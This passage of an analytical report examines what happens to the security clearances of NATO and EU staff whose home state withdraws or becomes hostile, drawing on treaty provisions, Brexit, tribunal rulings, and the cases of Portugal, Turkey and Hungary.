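The surviving rights belong to "the Parties", which are states. Article 3 requires each state to clear its own nationals before they take up duties involving information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above. It does not oblige the other members to accept the result, and it sets no end date for clearances issued by a state that later leaves. The analyst could hardly argue that her clearance was an acquired right, and her government would not have a much better case.

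Article 3 also requires members to help with one another's vetting on request. If another member asked for the analyst's records in 2028, her government could answer that the request was new and its duty to help had ended.

Membership of the alliance is legally separate from membership of the security agreement. The entry for the *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for the Security of Information* in the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the date the agreement entered into force for each state. Finland joined NATO in April 2023, and the agreement entered into force for it in August 2023. For Estonia, the agreement entered into force in January 2005, more than nine months after accession. A departing government might similarly give notice under the North Atlantic Treaty, which has its own one-year notice clause, and never denounce the security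 agreement. No article settles whether a state outside the alliance could remain bound by that agreement.

### No procedure for rejecting one member's clearances

Under NATO's personnel directive, the parent state grants, changes or revokes clearances one person at a time. The directive has no procedure for rejecting all of one member state's clearances, whether that state is leaving or staying.

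The directive does not cancel the analyst's clearance on the day her government leaves, either. But she probably cannot keep it past its expiry date, because a renewal, an extension or an interim clearance has to come from her parent state's authority, which will no longer belong to the system. She will also be a citizen of a non-NATO country. The directive has rules for such people when they work for a member's armed forces or ministries, but not when they work for NATO itself. It refers all other cases to the separate rules on sharing information with non-members.

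NATO's members could write the missing procedure, but a government under suspicion could block a rule aimed at it. The directive came from NATO's Security Committee, where every member has a seat, and NATO committees decide by consensus. The members would be more likely to agree on a procedure when none of them expected to be its target.

General treaty law offers another way to act against a member that stays. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), if one party commits a material breach of a treaty among several states, the others can suspend the treaty towards it by unanimous agreement. A state specially affected by the breach can invoke it to suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Handing NATO documents to a rival would surely count as a material breach. But a state must normally notify the other parties and give its reasons before suspending a treaty,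 which is awkward if the evidence comes from an intercepted message. Suspension would release the other members only from their duties to the offending state. Its citizens' clearances would stay on file, and NATO would still have to rely on withholding documents under the need-to-know rule.

### Ending a bilateral agreement

Many states also have treaties with individual partners on exchanging classified information, some of which replace secret agreements from the 1960s. The Netherlands and Sweden signed one in January 2024. NATO's agreement expressly leaves members free to make such treaties about their own information, so a government that denounced that agreement might still be bound to a dozen allies by separate treaties, each of which would also have to be ended.

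European bilateral treaties on classified information often provide that each state recognises the other's clearances. Either state can typically end the treaty on about six months' notice, and information already exchanged stays protected afterwards. Like Article 9, these clauses cover documents but not the people who hold clearances.

Japan and South Korea have an agreement on military information, signed in November 2016, that renews every year unless one side gives 90 days' notice. It too protects shared information after it ends. In August 2019, during a dispute over trade and wartime forced labour, South Korea gave notice. It suspended the notice on 22 November, hours before the agreement would have expired, and fully restored the agreement in March 2023. South Korea was using the notice largely as a bargaining tool and had not gone over to a rival. An organisation that cancelled a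 country's clearances on receiving such a notice would have had to reinstate them three months later.

### Brexit

Britain and the EU both wanted to go on cooperating when Britain left on 31 January 2020. Most EU rules continued to apply to Britain during a transition period that lasted until the end of that year. The Withdrawal Agreement deals with information more precisely than NATO's Article 9 does. It keeps the EU's security rules in force for classified information that Britain obtained before the transition ended, and for British information that the EU and its members held.

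Even this friendly arrangement let the EU exclude a whole nationality from some secrets. The Withdrawal Agreement allowed the EU to treat Britain as a non-member straight away in programmes that were due to continue after the transition and would have given participants sensitive security information reserved for member states or their nationals. Earlier still, in January 2018, the member states had voted to move the backup security centre for Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, from Britain to Spain, although nobody suspected the British of disloyalty.

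Most British officials at the European Commission kept their jobs after Brexit. EU officials must normally be citizens of a member state, and the Commission could have made the British ones resign. In March 2018 it decided not to, except in specific cases such as a conflict of interest. That decision covered employment, but neither the Withdrawal Agreement nor the Commission's security rules specify what should happen to the access authorisation of someone whose parent state has left. There seems to be no public count of British staff who kept or lost theirs.

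The general rules suggest that British staff would have lost their authorisations gradually. An authorisation issued in 2019 could have run until 2024, but to renew it the Commission would have needed a finding from a member state's authority, and Britain was no longer a member. Britain was willing to go on vouching for its citizens. UK Security Vetting updated its guidance 12 days after Britain left and still treated a British clearance as the basis for access to EU information. Security officers at the European Defence Agency, an EU body, could still use UK Security Vetting's system to check the clearances of British staff. Many British officials took Irish, Belgian or another EU nationality, which gave a remaining member state a reason to vet them.

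In December 2020 the two sides signed a new agreement on classified information exchanged between governments, and it entered into force in May 2021. Each side must protect what the other sends, but neither has to send anything. The agreement ends if the wider trade deal does, and either side can end that deal with roughly a year's notice.

Britain and the EU had three and a half years between the referendum and the departure to work this out, but they left staff clearances to rules written for other purposes. A hostile departure would probably allow less time, and the two governments might not be talking to each other.

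### Losing the clearance, then the job

If the analyst's clearance lapses or her government revokes it, she could lose her job as well as her access. According to Van Achter, NATO must end a staff member's appointment if their country withdraws their clearance or does not renew it. When the European Commission withdraws an authorisation, it moves the employee to other duties if it has any to offer.

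One EU agency had no such rules. *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2022) concerns a Romanian who worked for eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and police databases. It hired him in February 2018 on a five-year contract. Under the vacancy notice, he needed a SECRET clearance and the agency could dismiss him if he failed to get one. That November the Romanian authority gave a negative opinion because of offences from the late 1990s, although under Romanian law his record had been clean since 2004. The authority rejected his appeal, and he then appealed to a court in Bucharest.

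The agency did not wait for that court to rule. Its managers concluded that every post at eu-LISA required a clearance, so they could not transfer him. His last working day was 31 January 2020, almost two years after he started.

### Whether a court will look behind the national decision

The Romanian argued that the agency should have given him a hearing on the vetting result and could then have asked his government to explain it. The General Court found that he had never properly requested one. It added that the agency could seek clarification but did not have to. In any case, he had already put the argument about his clean record to the Romanian authority without success, and he could not show that a hearing would have changed the authority's opinion.

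That reasoning is sensible when the government is acting in good faith, but it would work against the analyst, because the more determined her government was to get rid of her, the less difference a hearing could make. She could still argue that an agency need not follow an opinion that a government gave in bad faith. The judges did not have to decide that point, because the man conceded that the national opinion bound the agency. However, the wording of the EU rules is against her, since they forbid an authorisation once the state has confirmed an unfavourable finding.

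The NATO Appeals Board had already taken a similar position in *Decision No. 18* (1970), which concerned a dismissal after a state had withdrawn a clearance. The board held that it had no power to review decisions by member states' authorities.

Van Achter describes a January 2014 ruling in which the judges assessed the legality of a dismissal as of the day it took effect, unless the parties had agreed otherwise. On that reasoning, the analyst's dismissal would stand even if her government fell and its successor restored her clearance. Van Achter attributes the ruling to the Appeals Board, but it probably came from the Board's replacement, the NATO Administrative Tribunal, which took over all appeals still pending on 30 June 2013 (NATO Administrative Tribunal, 2014).

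In 1955 the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff cases from many international bodies, ruled for Peter Duberg, an American at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. UNESCO's director-general had declined to renew his contract after he refused to answer questions from a board the US government had set up to check the loyalty of Americans at international organisations. The tribunal reasoned that if UNESCO helped one government enforce a loyalty inquiry, it would have to do the same for any of its 72 members. The following year the International Court of Justice upheld the tribunal's power to hear the case.

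The analyst would welcome that ruling, because the tribunal treated a government's view of its citizen's loyalty as something an international employer should keep at a distance. But Duberg's job, unlike hers, did not require a clearance, so the tribunal did not have to consider what an employer should do when its own rules make national approval a condition of the work.

She might do better against her own government if her state is still in the EU and its courts are still independent. In 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a Slovak company whose security clearance the Slovak authority had revoked. The Court held that a member state must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights when it withdraws access to EU classified information, and that the company must be told at least the substance of the reasons. The same reasoning probably applies to individuals.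 The ruling would not help her with NATO information.

An organisation that removed all of a country's citizens without waiting for their clearances to be revoked would face a different kind of lawsuit. Staff have long contested such dismissals. The NATO Appeals Board's *Decision No. 7* (1968), for example, concerned a dismissal and a complaint of nationality discrimination. In such a case, NATO would be defending its own decision and could not argue that a government had made it.

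### Finding another state to vouch for her

The analyst's best chance may be a new clearance from another member. NATO's directive lets members vet foreigners within their jurisdiction if national law permits, so three members could potentially issue one.

A second state of nationality has the strongest legal claim. If the analyst is also a French citizen, France can vet her and prosecute her for leaks. The directive does not specify which country counts as a dual national's parent state. Once her first country had left NATO, France would have to check especially carefully for a conflict of loyalty. It would also need records on her, but if she inherited her citizenship from her mother and has never lived in France, French files may contain little more than her date of birth.

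Belgium, the host state, can check more of her recent life because she has lived in Brussels for almost four years. Its services can ask her bank and neighbours and search their own files. But a COSMIC TOP SECRET investigation has to cover a longer period, and for the years before 2023 Belgium would depend largely on the hostile government, or on referees and other countries where she had lived. Belgium might also require her to have lived there longer, as Britain does for foreigners on NATO contracts.

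A third member, where she has no tie of nationality or residence, would find it hardest to show that she was within its jurisdiction. It could perhaps bring her there to work for a defence contractor and clear her under NATO's industrial rules, but those rules would no longer apply to her once her country left the alliance. Nor could it then simply hire her into its own defence ministry, because it would have to be willing to share similar secrets with her hostile home country.

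She therefore has fewer options once the state leaves, so NATO should look for a sponsor during the year of notice. It should start early, because a full investigation can take six months even when the records are available.

NATO already makes one exception to its nationality requirement. The directive treats permanent residents of Canada as NATO nationals, whatever passport they hold. The members could extend this to long-term residents of other NATO countries, which would give an employee in Brussels whose state has left a way to stay in the clearance system without changing her citizenship.

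A new clearance might still not save her job. If Belgium cleared her and her own government then revoked the old clearance, the directive has no rule for choosing between the two. NATO could reasonably rely on the Belgian clearance to give her access. But as Van Achter describes the rule, NATO must dismiss her if her country of nationality withdraws her clearance, and she is not a Belgian national. If she had a second nationality, that wording could apply to either country.

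## What organisations did when they stopped trusting a member: Portugal, Turkey and Hungary

The rules give the analyst little guidance, but NATO and the EU have dealt with distrusted governments before. Communists loyal to Moscow joined Portugal's government in 1974. In 2016 Turkey turned against many of its own officers in NATO posts, whom the other allies still trusted. Hungary ran an intelligence network against the EU institutions in the 2010s, and in March 2026 its foreign minister was accused of briefing Moscow on EU meetings. All three countries remained members, and there seems to be no public record of NATO or the EU cancelling the clearances of everyone of a particular nationality.

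### Portugal, 1974 to 1975

On 25 April 1974, officers of the Armed Forces Movement overthrew the dictatorship that had ruled Portugal since before the Second World War. Portugal was a founding member of NATO and received its documents. The new leaders promised to honour the country's treaties. But the provisional government formed that May included Álvaro Cunhal, the leader of the Communist Party, which was closely aligned with the Soviet Union. In July Vasco Gonçalves, an officer sympathetic to the communists, became prime minister.

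The allies worried most about nuclear secrets. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group is a committee of defence ministers that discusses how the alliance might use nuclear weapons, and at the time the smaller members took turns attending. In the autumn of 1974, when Portugal's turn was due, the allies reportedly postponed a meeting rather than hold it with a Portuguese minister present. Portugal then stayed out of the group's work for a time, and the other members limited the sensitive papers they sent to Lisbon. The Portuguese government does not seem to have contested this in public.

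NATO took no formal step against Portugal's membership, and the North Atlantic Treaty has no clause for suspending or expelling a member. In May 1975 the US president, Gerald Ford, said publicly that he did not see how an alliance formed against communism could contain a significant communist element. He raised the matter with Portugal's prime minister, Vasco Gonçalves, at a NATO summit in Brussels that month. Henry Kissinger, Ford's secretary of state, feared that Portugal was already lost to the communists. Frank Carlucci, the American ambassador in Lisbon, argued that isolating the country would weaken the socialists and moderate officers who were resisting them. The Ford administration largely followed Carlucci's advice.

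Portuguese officers went on serving in NATO's military structure, including at a headquarters in Oeiras, near Lisbon. There seems to be no public record of NATO asking Portugal to vet them again or rejecting their clearances as a group. Most of those clearances must have dated from the old regime, whose political police hunted communists, so the vetting was, if anything, too alert to the communist influence the allies now feared. The allies doubted the new ministers and anyone they might clear in future.

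Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, later claimed that Portuguese communists had delivered a truckload of papers from the old regime's political police to the Soviet embassy. The Portuguese Communist Party has rejected such claims. If Kalugin was right, the Soviet Union obtained a good deal of private information about Portuguese citizens, and NATO could not have prevented this by limiting what it sent to Lisbon.

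On 25 November 1975, moderate officers put down a left-wing military revolt. The Socialists won the parliamentary election of April 1976 and governed without the communists. Portugal later rejoined nuclear planning. The allies never had to prove that Cunhal or anyone else had passed a document to Moscow, and they had no formal decision to reverse.

### Turkish officers at NATO after July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The attempt failed, and more than 240 people died. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric living in Pennsylvania, who denied involvement. It then dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, including soldiers, judges and teachers.

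The purge reached NATO within weeks. In October 2016 Reuters reported on a classified military order of 27 September that gave 149 Turkish officers at NATO headquarters and commands three days to return home. A Turkish military official said Ankara had by then dismissed about 400 of its military staff at the alliance. Some of those who obeyed the order went to prison. In December General Curtis Scaparrotti, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said he had lost about 150 Turkish officers. These figures overlap. The 149 were the officers named in one order, the 400 were all the staff dismissed up to October, and the 150 were the officers lost from Scaparrotti's own command.

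Scaparrotti described the officers as talented and capable, and said that losing them had degraded his staff's work. Their own government had changed its opinion of them while their standing with the alliance stayed the same, and under NATO's rules the government's opinion was decisive.

Some refused to go home. Rear Admiral Mustafa Zeki Uğurlu, who was posted to a NATO command in Norfolk, Virginia, asked the United States for asylum that August. In November NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, confirmed that several Turkish officers had sought asylum in the countries where they were serving, and said the decision was up to those countries. Norway granted asylum to four soldiers and a military attaché in March 2017, and Germany accepted some Turkish soldiers two months later. There is no reliable total for NATO officers alone, because national asylum figures count them together with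 diplomats, officials and their families.

NATO has not published what happened to the dismissed Turkish officers' clearances. Turkey had both issued the clearances and seconded the officers, so an officer it dismissed probably lost his post and, with it, any need to know NATO secrets. Whether Ankara also sent a notice revoking each clearance would have made little difference. Even an ally that took an officer in could not give him back his NATO job, because the post was Turkey's to fill.

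Some of the dismissed officers may have been involved in the coup, but NATO could not judge each case without the Turkish evidence, and Turkey treated the matter as its own affair. To keep such people, an organisation would have needed posts that did not belong to their government and a way to investigate them without its help, and NATO had neither.

The allies did not cut Turkey off from NATO's secrets in response to the purge. Three years later, however, the United States removed it from the F-35 project, an American-led programme in which several allies, including Turkey, paid for and helped build a combat aircraft. Turkey had bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system, and the United States feared that Russia could use the system to learn how to detect the aircraft. In June 2019 the Pentagon told Turkey that its pilots in training and its staff at the project's office would have to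 leave by the end of July. The first parts of the S-400 arrived on 12 July, and the White House announced Turkey's removal five days later.

The Turkish pilots and engineers lost their access because of a purchase by their government, though the United States had not accused them of anything. The analyst's position is very similar. The United States could remove the Turks' access openly because it controlled the technology, ran the project office and had most of the training on its own soil. NATO, which decides by consensus, had none of those advantages over Turkey.

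### Hungary's network in Brussels

From 2010, Viktor Orbán's governments quarrelled with the European Commission over media freedom, the courts and the use of EU money. Commission staff, some of them Hungarian, were drafting reports on all of these. Panyi and Pethő (2024) reported in *Hungary’s spying on EU officials sparked intelligence infighting* that the Information Office, Hungary's foreign intelligence service, had watched EU anti-fraud investigators looking into a company of Orbán's son-in-law. The service had also created a department to spy on the EU institutions.

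*Inside the Fall of Viktor Orbán's Secret Brussels Spy Network* (Panyi, 2025) gives the fullest account of what that meant in Brussels. Panyi worked with Belgian and German journalists and interviewed more than a dozen insiders. The service first used state databases to profile every Hungarian at the Commission who might be useful, and picked out those worth approaching. About half a dozen officers posing as diplomats at Hungary's mission to the EU then contacted them, offering money or career help, or appealing to patriotism. They did not pursue foreigners in this way.

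One officer, whom Panyi calls V., met a Commission official two to four times a year between 2015 and 2017, usually in a park. V. eventually asked the official to sign a paper that would make him a secret collaborator. V. knew that money would not tempt him, so he offered to find funding for an organisation the official cared about. The official refused. In early 2014 another official travelled to Budapest for what he thought was a consultation with several people at the foreign ministry. The venue changed at the last minute to a café in a shopping centre, where one man, whose business card gave no job title, asked him for internal Commission documents. He refused and left.

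The officers wanted influence as well as information. Hungarian staff working on economic policy told colleagues that the supposed diplomats had pressed them to add or remove passages in Commission reports. Someone who gave in might never have taken a classified document out of the building, and checking who had opened which file would not have revealed what they had done.

The officer whom Panyi calls E. spent 2013 and 2014 at the Hungarian mission, mapping which Hungarians worked where. The Information Office then seconded E. to an EU counter-intelligence unit as a national expert. Two Commission officials who had met E. at the mission recognised the name in a staff directory and wrote to the security department. According to one of them, the department thanked them and said that the matter was not serious, because E. had not worked on anything of interest to Hungary and was due to leave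 within days. The other believed that E. had been able to see the whole personnel database.

The Commission's 2015 rules handle cases like E.'s badly, because they leave the Commission little room to refuse a seconded expert whom a hostile state has cleared. E.'s secondment probably began around the time those rules took effect, so it is unclear whether they applied. Either way, the security department took lightly a warning from people who had met E. in another role.

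One Commission official complained to Panyi that the clearance process itself exposes staff, because the intelligence service of a country that has turned hostile learns from vetting requests which of its citizens work on the most sensitive subjects. The official cited no case of Hungary identifying someone this way, but doing so would take no special tradecraft. The analyst's government, for example, would learn from a routine renewal request that she was still in a post that required access to secrets.

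The network failed because its work was rushed. The prime minister's office sent the officers in Brussels tasks due within a day, and some of them began sending their contacts unencrypted text messages. V. recruited so openly that some EU employees reported him. He was exposed in 2017, which brought down most of the network.

### What the Commission's inquiry found

On 9 October 2025, the Commission set up an internal group to look into allegations of Hungarian spying (Zsiros, 2025, *European Commission probes alleged Hungarian spy network in Brussels*). Transparency International EU's *Joint letter requesting a committee of inquiry on Hungary spy allegations* (2025) asked the European Parliament to hold its own inquiry. The Commission closed its investigation on 8 May 2026, and a summary leaked that July.

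According to Telex's *Hungarian spy ring targeted EU officials, Commission probe concludes* (2026), which relies on Politico's reading of the document, the Commission accepted the main claims. Hungarian intelligence had sent several officers to the mission between 2013 and 2016. The officers had approached Commission officials of Hungarian nationality and tried to collect detailed information on subjects important to their government. They were discreet at first but became much more open from 2015, and Hungarians in the EU institutions eventually knew what they were doing.

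The inquiry did not establish who had ordered this. The Commission said its limited tools had prevented it from attributing responsibility to anyone beyond the officers themselves. Its spokesman said it had no evidence that any employee had been successfully recruited (Zsiros, 2026, *EU clears Hungary’s Várhelyi in Brussels spying probe*). The Commission had also identified no "serious" security breach (Agence Europe, 2026, *Allegations of internal spying by Hungary*).

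These negative findings deserve limited weight. The Commission is not a police force and could not make the Hungarian government hand over the service's files, and officers under diplomatic cover had immunity. It depended on its own staff to come forward, and those who had turned the service down were the most willing to do so. Panyi did not know how many had agreed either. One of his sources said the service normally met its recruits in Hungary, where EU security staff could not watch.

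News reports date the network differently, mostly because the dates cover different things. Euronews' *Leaked EU document confirms Hungarian spy ring, renews pressure on Commissioner Várhelyi* (2026) gives 2012 to 2018, while Telex and bne IntelliNews' *EU investigation confirms spy network at Hungarian diplomatic mission in Brussels* (2026), which both follow Politico, give 2013 to 2016. The longer range matches Panyi's original investigation and covers all the incidents his sources described from the period when one minister, János Lázár, oversaw the Information Office. The shorter range is the Commission's estimate of when officers arrived and when their activity stopped.

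The two accounts differ on when the network ended. To the Commission's knowledge, the activity ceased in 2016, but Panyi's source was still meeting V. in 2017, the year V.'s cover collapsed. The Commission began its inquiry eight years later and had few powers, so 2017 seems the better date. Neither account establishes what the service did in Brussels afterwards, though Panyi found that an undercover officer was still on the mission's staff list a few years ago.

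### The commissioner

Olivér Várhelyi became deputy head of the Hungarian mission in 2011 and led it from 2015 to 2019. He then joined the Commission, where he is now responsible for health and animal welfare. When the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, questioned him in October 2025, he said he had been unaware of any attempts to recruit Commission staff, according to the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 13/10/2025* (2025). Panyi thinks he almost certainly knew that officers under his authority were spying, since he ran the mission and received their reports. Péter Magyar, who worked there until 2015 and is now Hungary's prime minister, has said that Várhelyi did not tell the whole truth. The inquiry did not establish whether Várhelyi knew.

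When asked how Várhelyi had passed security screening in 2019, the Commission's spokesman said he did not think the Commission had this type of information then. If Panyi's sources are right, EU employees had reported V. by 2017, so the Commission's security staff probably knew about the network, even if those who screened Várhelyi did not.

Von der Leyen has the legal power to remove a commissioner, but nobody has ever dismissed one individually, according to Spotmedia's *The EU could hardly wait to get rid of Orban*. An unnamed commissioner told Politico that commissioners can sideline a colleague instead. The article gives the example of Janusz Wojciechowski, a Pole whose party lost power at home in 2023. He kept his title until 2024, but meetings and decisions went ahead without him.

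Várhelyi has so far kept his post and his workload. Law professor Alberto Alemanno argues that the findings show a lack of independence incompatible with the office, according to HEC Paris' *Leaked EU document confirms Hungarian spy ring, renews pressure on Commissioner Várhelyi*.

Lower-ranking Hungarian staff had given no cause for suspicion other than their nationality. István Szent-Iványi, a former Hungarian deputy foreign minister, warned when the story broke that colleagues would now see them as potential spies. No report suggests that the Commission withdrew their authorisations or asked for new investigations, which it would have had to ask Hungary to carry out.

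### The foreign minister's calls to Moscow

On 21 March 2026, three weeks before a Hungarian election, the Washington Post reported that Péter Szijjártó, Hungary's foreign minister, had regularly used breaks in EU meetings to call his Russian counterpart, Sergey Lavrov. Unnamed European security officials said he told Lavrov what ministers had discussed and which solutions they were considering. Wakulska's *Hungarian minister shared EU confidential information with Russia for years, report claims* says Szijjártó called the report fake news meant to help the opposition. Orbán ordered an investigation into the wiretapping of his minister, although CP24's *EU ‘concerned’ by reports Hungary leaked information to Russia* pointed out that the Post had not mentioned any wiretapping.

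Stronger evidence came ten days later in *Kremlin Hotline* (Cieśla, Gielewska and colleagues, 2026), which contained extracts from recordings and transcripts of several of Szijjártó's calls with Russian officials between 2023 and 2025. On 30 August 2024 he told Lavrov about an argument he had had with Gabrielius Landsbergis of Lithuania the day before, in a closed meeting of EU foreign ministers. Landsbergis confirmed that the argument had taken place. In the same call, Lavrov asked for help removing a Russian oligarch's sister from the EU's sanctions list. Szijjártó said that Hungary and Slovakia would propose it, and she came off the list seven months later.

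That call took place the day after the meeting, so it does not prove that Szijjártó briefed Lavrov during breaks. Another leak in April provided stronger evidence. According to Euronews (2026), it concerned a conversation during a break at the December 2023 summit, when EU leaders were discussing whether to open membership talks with Ukraine. Szijjártó blamed foreign intelligence services for the leaks and said they were trying to influence the election.

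The published extracts contain gossip, negotiating positions and promises of help, but nothing that is obviously a classified document. The information would still have been valuable to Russia, which could learn where the other governments disagreed before they decided. Clearances offered no protection, because ministers can be exempt from vetting and a foreign minister attends these meetings by right.

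### Smaller meetings

Other governments had quietly been more careful around Hungarian officials for years. Landsbergis told Politico that before NATO's 2023 summit in Vilnius, envoys spoke only in formal terms while the Hungarian delegation was present, then met again without it to discuss what the summit could achieve. By 2024, he and other foreign ministers were limiting what they said in front of Szijjártó. Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, wrote that the suspicion was one reason he spoke at EU summits only when strictly necessary. Euromaidan Press' *EU sidelines Hungary in closed-door meetings as diplomats cite suspected Kremlin back-channel* (2026) gives these accounts at length.

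Politico also reported that the EU was restricting the flow of confidential material to Hungary. One European official said disloyal members were the main reason most of the important diplomacy had moved to smaller groups. Aravot's *EU limits sensitive data sharing with Hungary over Russia leak fears* (2026), which reprints the start of that report, lists some of these groups: the Weimar group of France, Germany and Poland, the eight Nordic and Baltic countries, and a ten-nation military force.

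Two diplomats disagreed, telling the Kyiv Independent (*Suspected leaks to Moscow rattle EU*) that such groups existed to align countries with shared interests, not to get round any member. Many of the groups are older than the dispute with Hungary. Both accounts can be true, since governments may keep using an old format for a new reason. So the number of small meetings doesn't measure how far the other governments distrusted Hungary.

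In one case, EU officials apparently refused Hungary specific papers. In a recorded call of June 2025, Szijjártó complained to Russia's deputy energy minister that he could not see the documents behind a proposal to sanction 2Rivers, a Dubai company that traded Russian oil. The officials had told him they could find no clear Hungarian interest in the matter. The refusal resembles the need-to-know rule, applied to a government instead of an employee. Like that rule, it let officials withhold papers without having to say whether they trusted him.

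A diplomat told Euractiv that NATO allies also did not discuss certain operational plans for Ukraine in front of Hungarian officials, mainly because Hungary took no part in the military support and training concerned. European Pravda's *Media* (2026) reports a NATO source's view that Hungary had behaved far more responsibly in the alliance than in the EU. NATO may therefore have had less to fear from Hungary than the EU did, and a neutral reason for leaving it out of the discussions that worried NATO most.

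Individual countries also limited what they shared. Belgium's intelligence services still officially counted Hungary as a cooperative partner and thought highly of its officers. But Panyi writes that by 2025 they were sending Hungary and Slovakia mostly low-risk reports, which the two could probably get through NATO or the EU anyway. They did this because of Orbán's policy towards Russia, not because of the old network in Brussels. They had no concrete evidence that the Hungarian services had passed anything to Moscow.

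All these measures left a gap around the organisations' own staff. A small group of governments can keep its discussions from a Hungarian minister, but once it turns the result into a formal EU proposal, Commission staff, some of them Hungarian, will work on the file. A Hungarian official loyal to the Commission gained nothing from her government's exclusion and may have found colleagues more guarded with her. Nobody has published evidence on how often either problem occurred.

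### Why Hungary kept its seat

Diplomats told the Kyiv Independent that there was no way to exclude Hungary from the meetings where the EU makes decisions. All 27 members are entitled to attend them. Sanctions and foreign policy need unanimity, so the government that others suspected of helping Russia could also veto measures against Russia. Landsbergis said it would be appropriate to ban Hungary from all official EU and NATO meetings, but he was no longer in office and did not have to find a legal basis for the ban.

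Under Article 7 of its founding treaty, the EU can suspend some of a member's rights, including its vote. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, wanted to press on with that procedure against Hungary. Suspension requires all the other members to agree that the country is seriously and persistently breaching the EU's values, and Slovakia, which had helped Hungary over sanctions, would probably have refused. The procedure was also designed for states that abandon democracy or the rule of law, and suspending a country's vote does not in itself exclude it from meetings.

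Five diplomats and officials told Politico that the EU would not respond formally before the Hungarian election on 12 April, because Orbán could have used a response in his campaign. The Commission only called the reports "greatly concerning" and asked the Hungarian government to explain.

One diplomat proposed that the EU classify more of its documents and discussions. Much of what passes between ministers is confidential only by custom, and the diplomat thought a formal marking would deter leaks and make investigations more automatic. That might help against a careless official, but it would do less against a foreign minister whose prime minister approves of the calls, because his own state's authorities would normally be the ones to investigate and prosecute him.

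### After the election

Magyar's party, Tisza, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament. According to Euronews (2026), he interrupted his first press conference the next day to read out a note accusing Szijjártó of shredding confidential documents at the foreign ministry. The ministry had not responded at the time. Magyar took office in May, and on 16 July he announced an official investigation into Szijjártó's relations with Russia. Bandouil reports in *Hungary opens investigation into former FM Szijjarto's Russia ties* that the details are secret because the investigation involves classified papers. No court has ruled on whether Szijjártó broke the law.

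Hungary's relations with its allies improved quickly. In August the new defence minister, Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, declared that Hungary was "back", which *Hungary's New Government is 'All in on NATO'* (West, 2026) describes as a running motto. In October von der Leyen told the Hungarian parliament that the EU had restored the country's access to several programmes and funds, according to *EU restores funding to Hungary after anti-corruption reforms* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

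That decision about money was public and set conditions that Hungary had to meet, but nobody has announced an equivalent decision about secrets. No government formally restricted Hungary's access to information, so none has to declare the restriction over. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Belgian intelligence now sends Budapest its better reports or whether the small groups have let Hungary back in.

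The change of government also left existing clearances unchanged. A Hungarian cleared in 2022 can normally still use that clearance, although the authority that issued it worked under a government that others suspected. The new government has the files and could review doubtful cases in a way the Commission could not. Some files may be incomplete, however, if the accusation of shredding is true and the shredding went beyond one ministry.

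### Restricting states and rejecting people

| Case | What changed | Cleared staff | Formal act | Informal measures | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 1974–75 | Communists entered the government | No known mass rejection of clearances | None against its membership | Portugal stayed out of nuclear planning and received fewer sensitive papers | Moderates won; Portugal later resumed nuclear planning |
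| Turkey at NATO, from 2016 | The state turned on its own officers | Hundreds dismissed or recalled; some won asylum | Turkey's own orders | None known against the officers by NATO | Turkey kept control of its posts |
| Turkey in the F-35 project, 2019 | Turkey bought a Russian air defence system | Pilots and project staff had to leave | The United States removed Turkey from the project | None needed | Turkey remained in NATO |
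| Hungary in the EU, 2012–26 | The state spied on EU institutions and was later accused of briefing Russia | No known mass rejection of clearances | An internal inquiry with no penalties | Smaller meetings, guarded speech and fewer papers | The government lost an election; the lifting of restrictions is not public |

In the cases of Portugal and Hungary, other members restricted what they told the state and, as far as anyone knows, did not change its citizens' clearances. Restricting information is easier than removing clearances. An employee who loses her access can go to a tribunal and ask for reasons, but an ambassador who is left off an invitation list has no appeal. Withholding a paper also needs no vote, and governments can stop whenever they like or deny having done it.

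However, the public record may understate how often organisations restricted individual officials, particularly in intelligence and counter-intelligence units, because these restrictions are less visible than meetings held without a member state. Ministers tell reporters about the meetings they hold without Hungary, but a manager who gives a Hungarian official's file to a Danish colleague has every reason to keep quiet, and the official may never be sure why it happened.

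Organisations do act against individuals when they suspect them personally. NATO investigated the Spanish officer at Northwood, and SHAPE's security staff reported the Canadian intern. Neither came from a state that the allies distrusted. The Commission's handling of E. is an exception, because the security department let the secondment run out even though two colleagues had given a specific warning.

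Turkey in 2016 does not fit the pattern. NATO had no quarrel with the Turkish officers and took no action against Turkey, but it still lost the officers, through the second of the two opposite errors that a hostile government can force on an organisation. Smaller meetings would not have helped, because NATO trusted these officers and could not keep them.

The F-35 case is the clearest example of outsiders removing a state's personnel because of what the state had done. The project had one dominant partner, a defined technology and a list of people with access, and its rules let that partner act without the others' consent. In NATO and the EU, by contrast, a distrusted government has a seat and often a veto, and there are years of precedent for leaving it in place. Its citizens on the staff mostly keep their posts while the other members wait for the next election.

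## Whether an international organisation can vet its own staff

An independent vetting service is a unit of an international organisation that investigates staff and decides whether to trust them without depending on the parent state. An organisation with such a service would not have to wait for an election in a member state, or for Belgium to agree to clear the analyst. No international organisation seems to have a complete one, though a few have done parts of the job. The US government ran the loyalty checks on American UN staff in the 1950s, so those were not independent vetting by the UN.

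Suppose that NATO had such a service, and that it opened the analyst's case in December 2026, when her government gave notice of withdrawal.

### Six requirements

| Requirement | Available without the parent state? | What the analyst's case would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Consent and a questionnaire | Yes | Reliable certificates from her own government |
| Police and intelligence records | Only those of other states | Records of her life before she moved abroad |
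| Investigators allowed to work in member states | Yes, in states that agree | Interviews in her home country |
| Power to decide | Yes, if the other members accept the decisions | Nothing, if NATO had the power before the dispute began |
| An appeal route | Yes | Possibly a full view of the evidence against her |
| Protection for files | Largely | Nothing that her government could supply |

NATO could easily get the analyst to complete the questionnaire by making consent to vetting a condition of classified posts, as the European Commission already does. She could also collect a good deal of evidence herself, such as bank statements, old contracts and diplomas. But she would have to ask her own government for a certificate that she has no criminal record, and it could refuse or invent a conviction.

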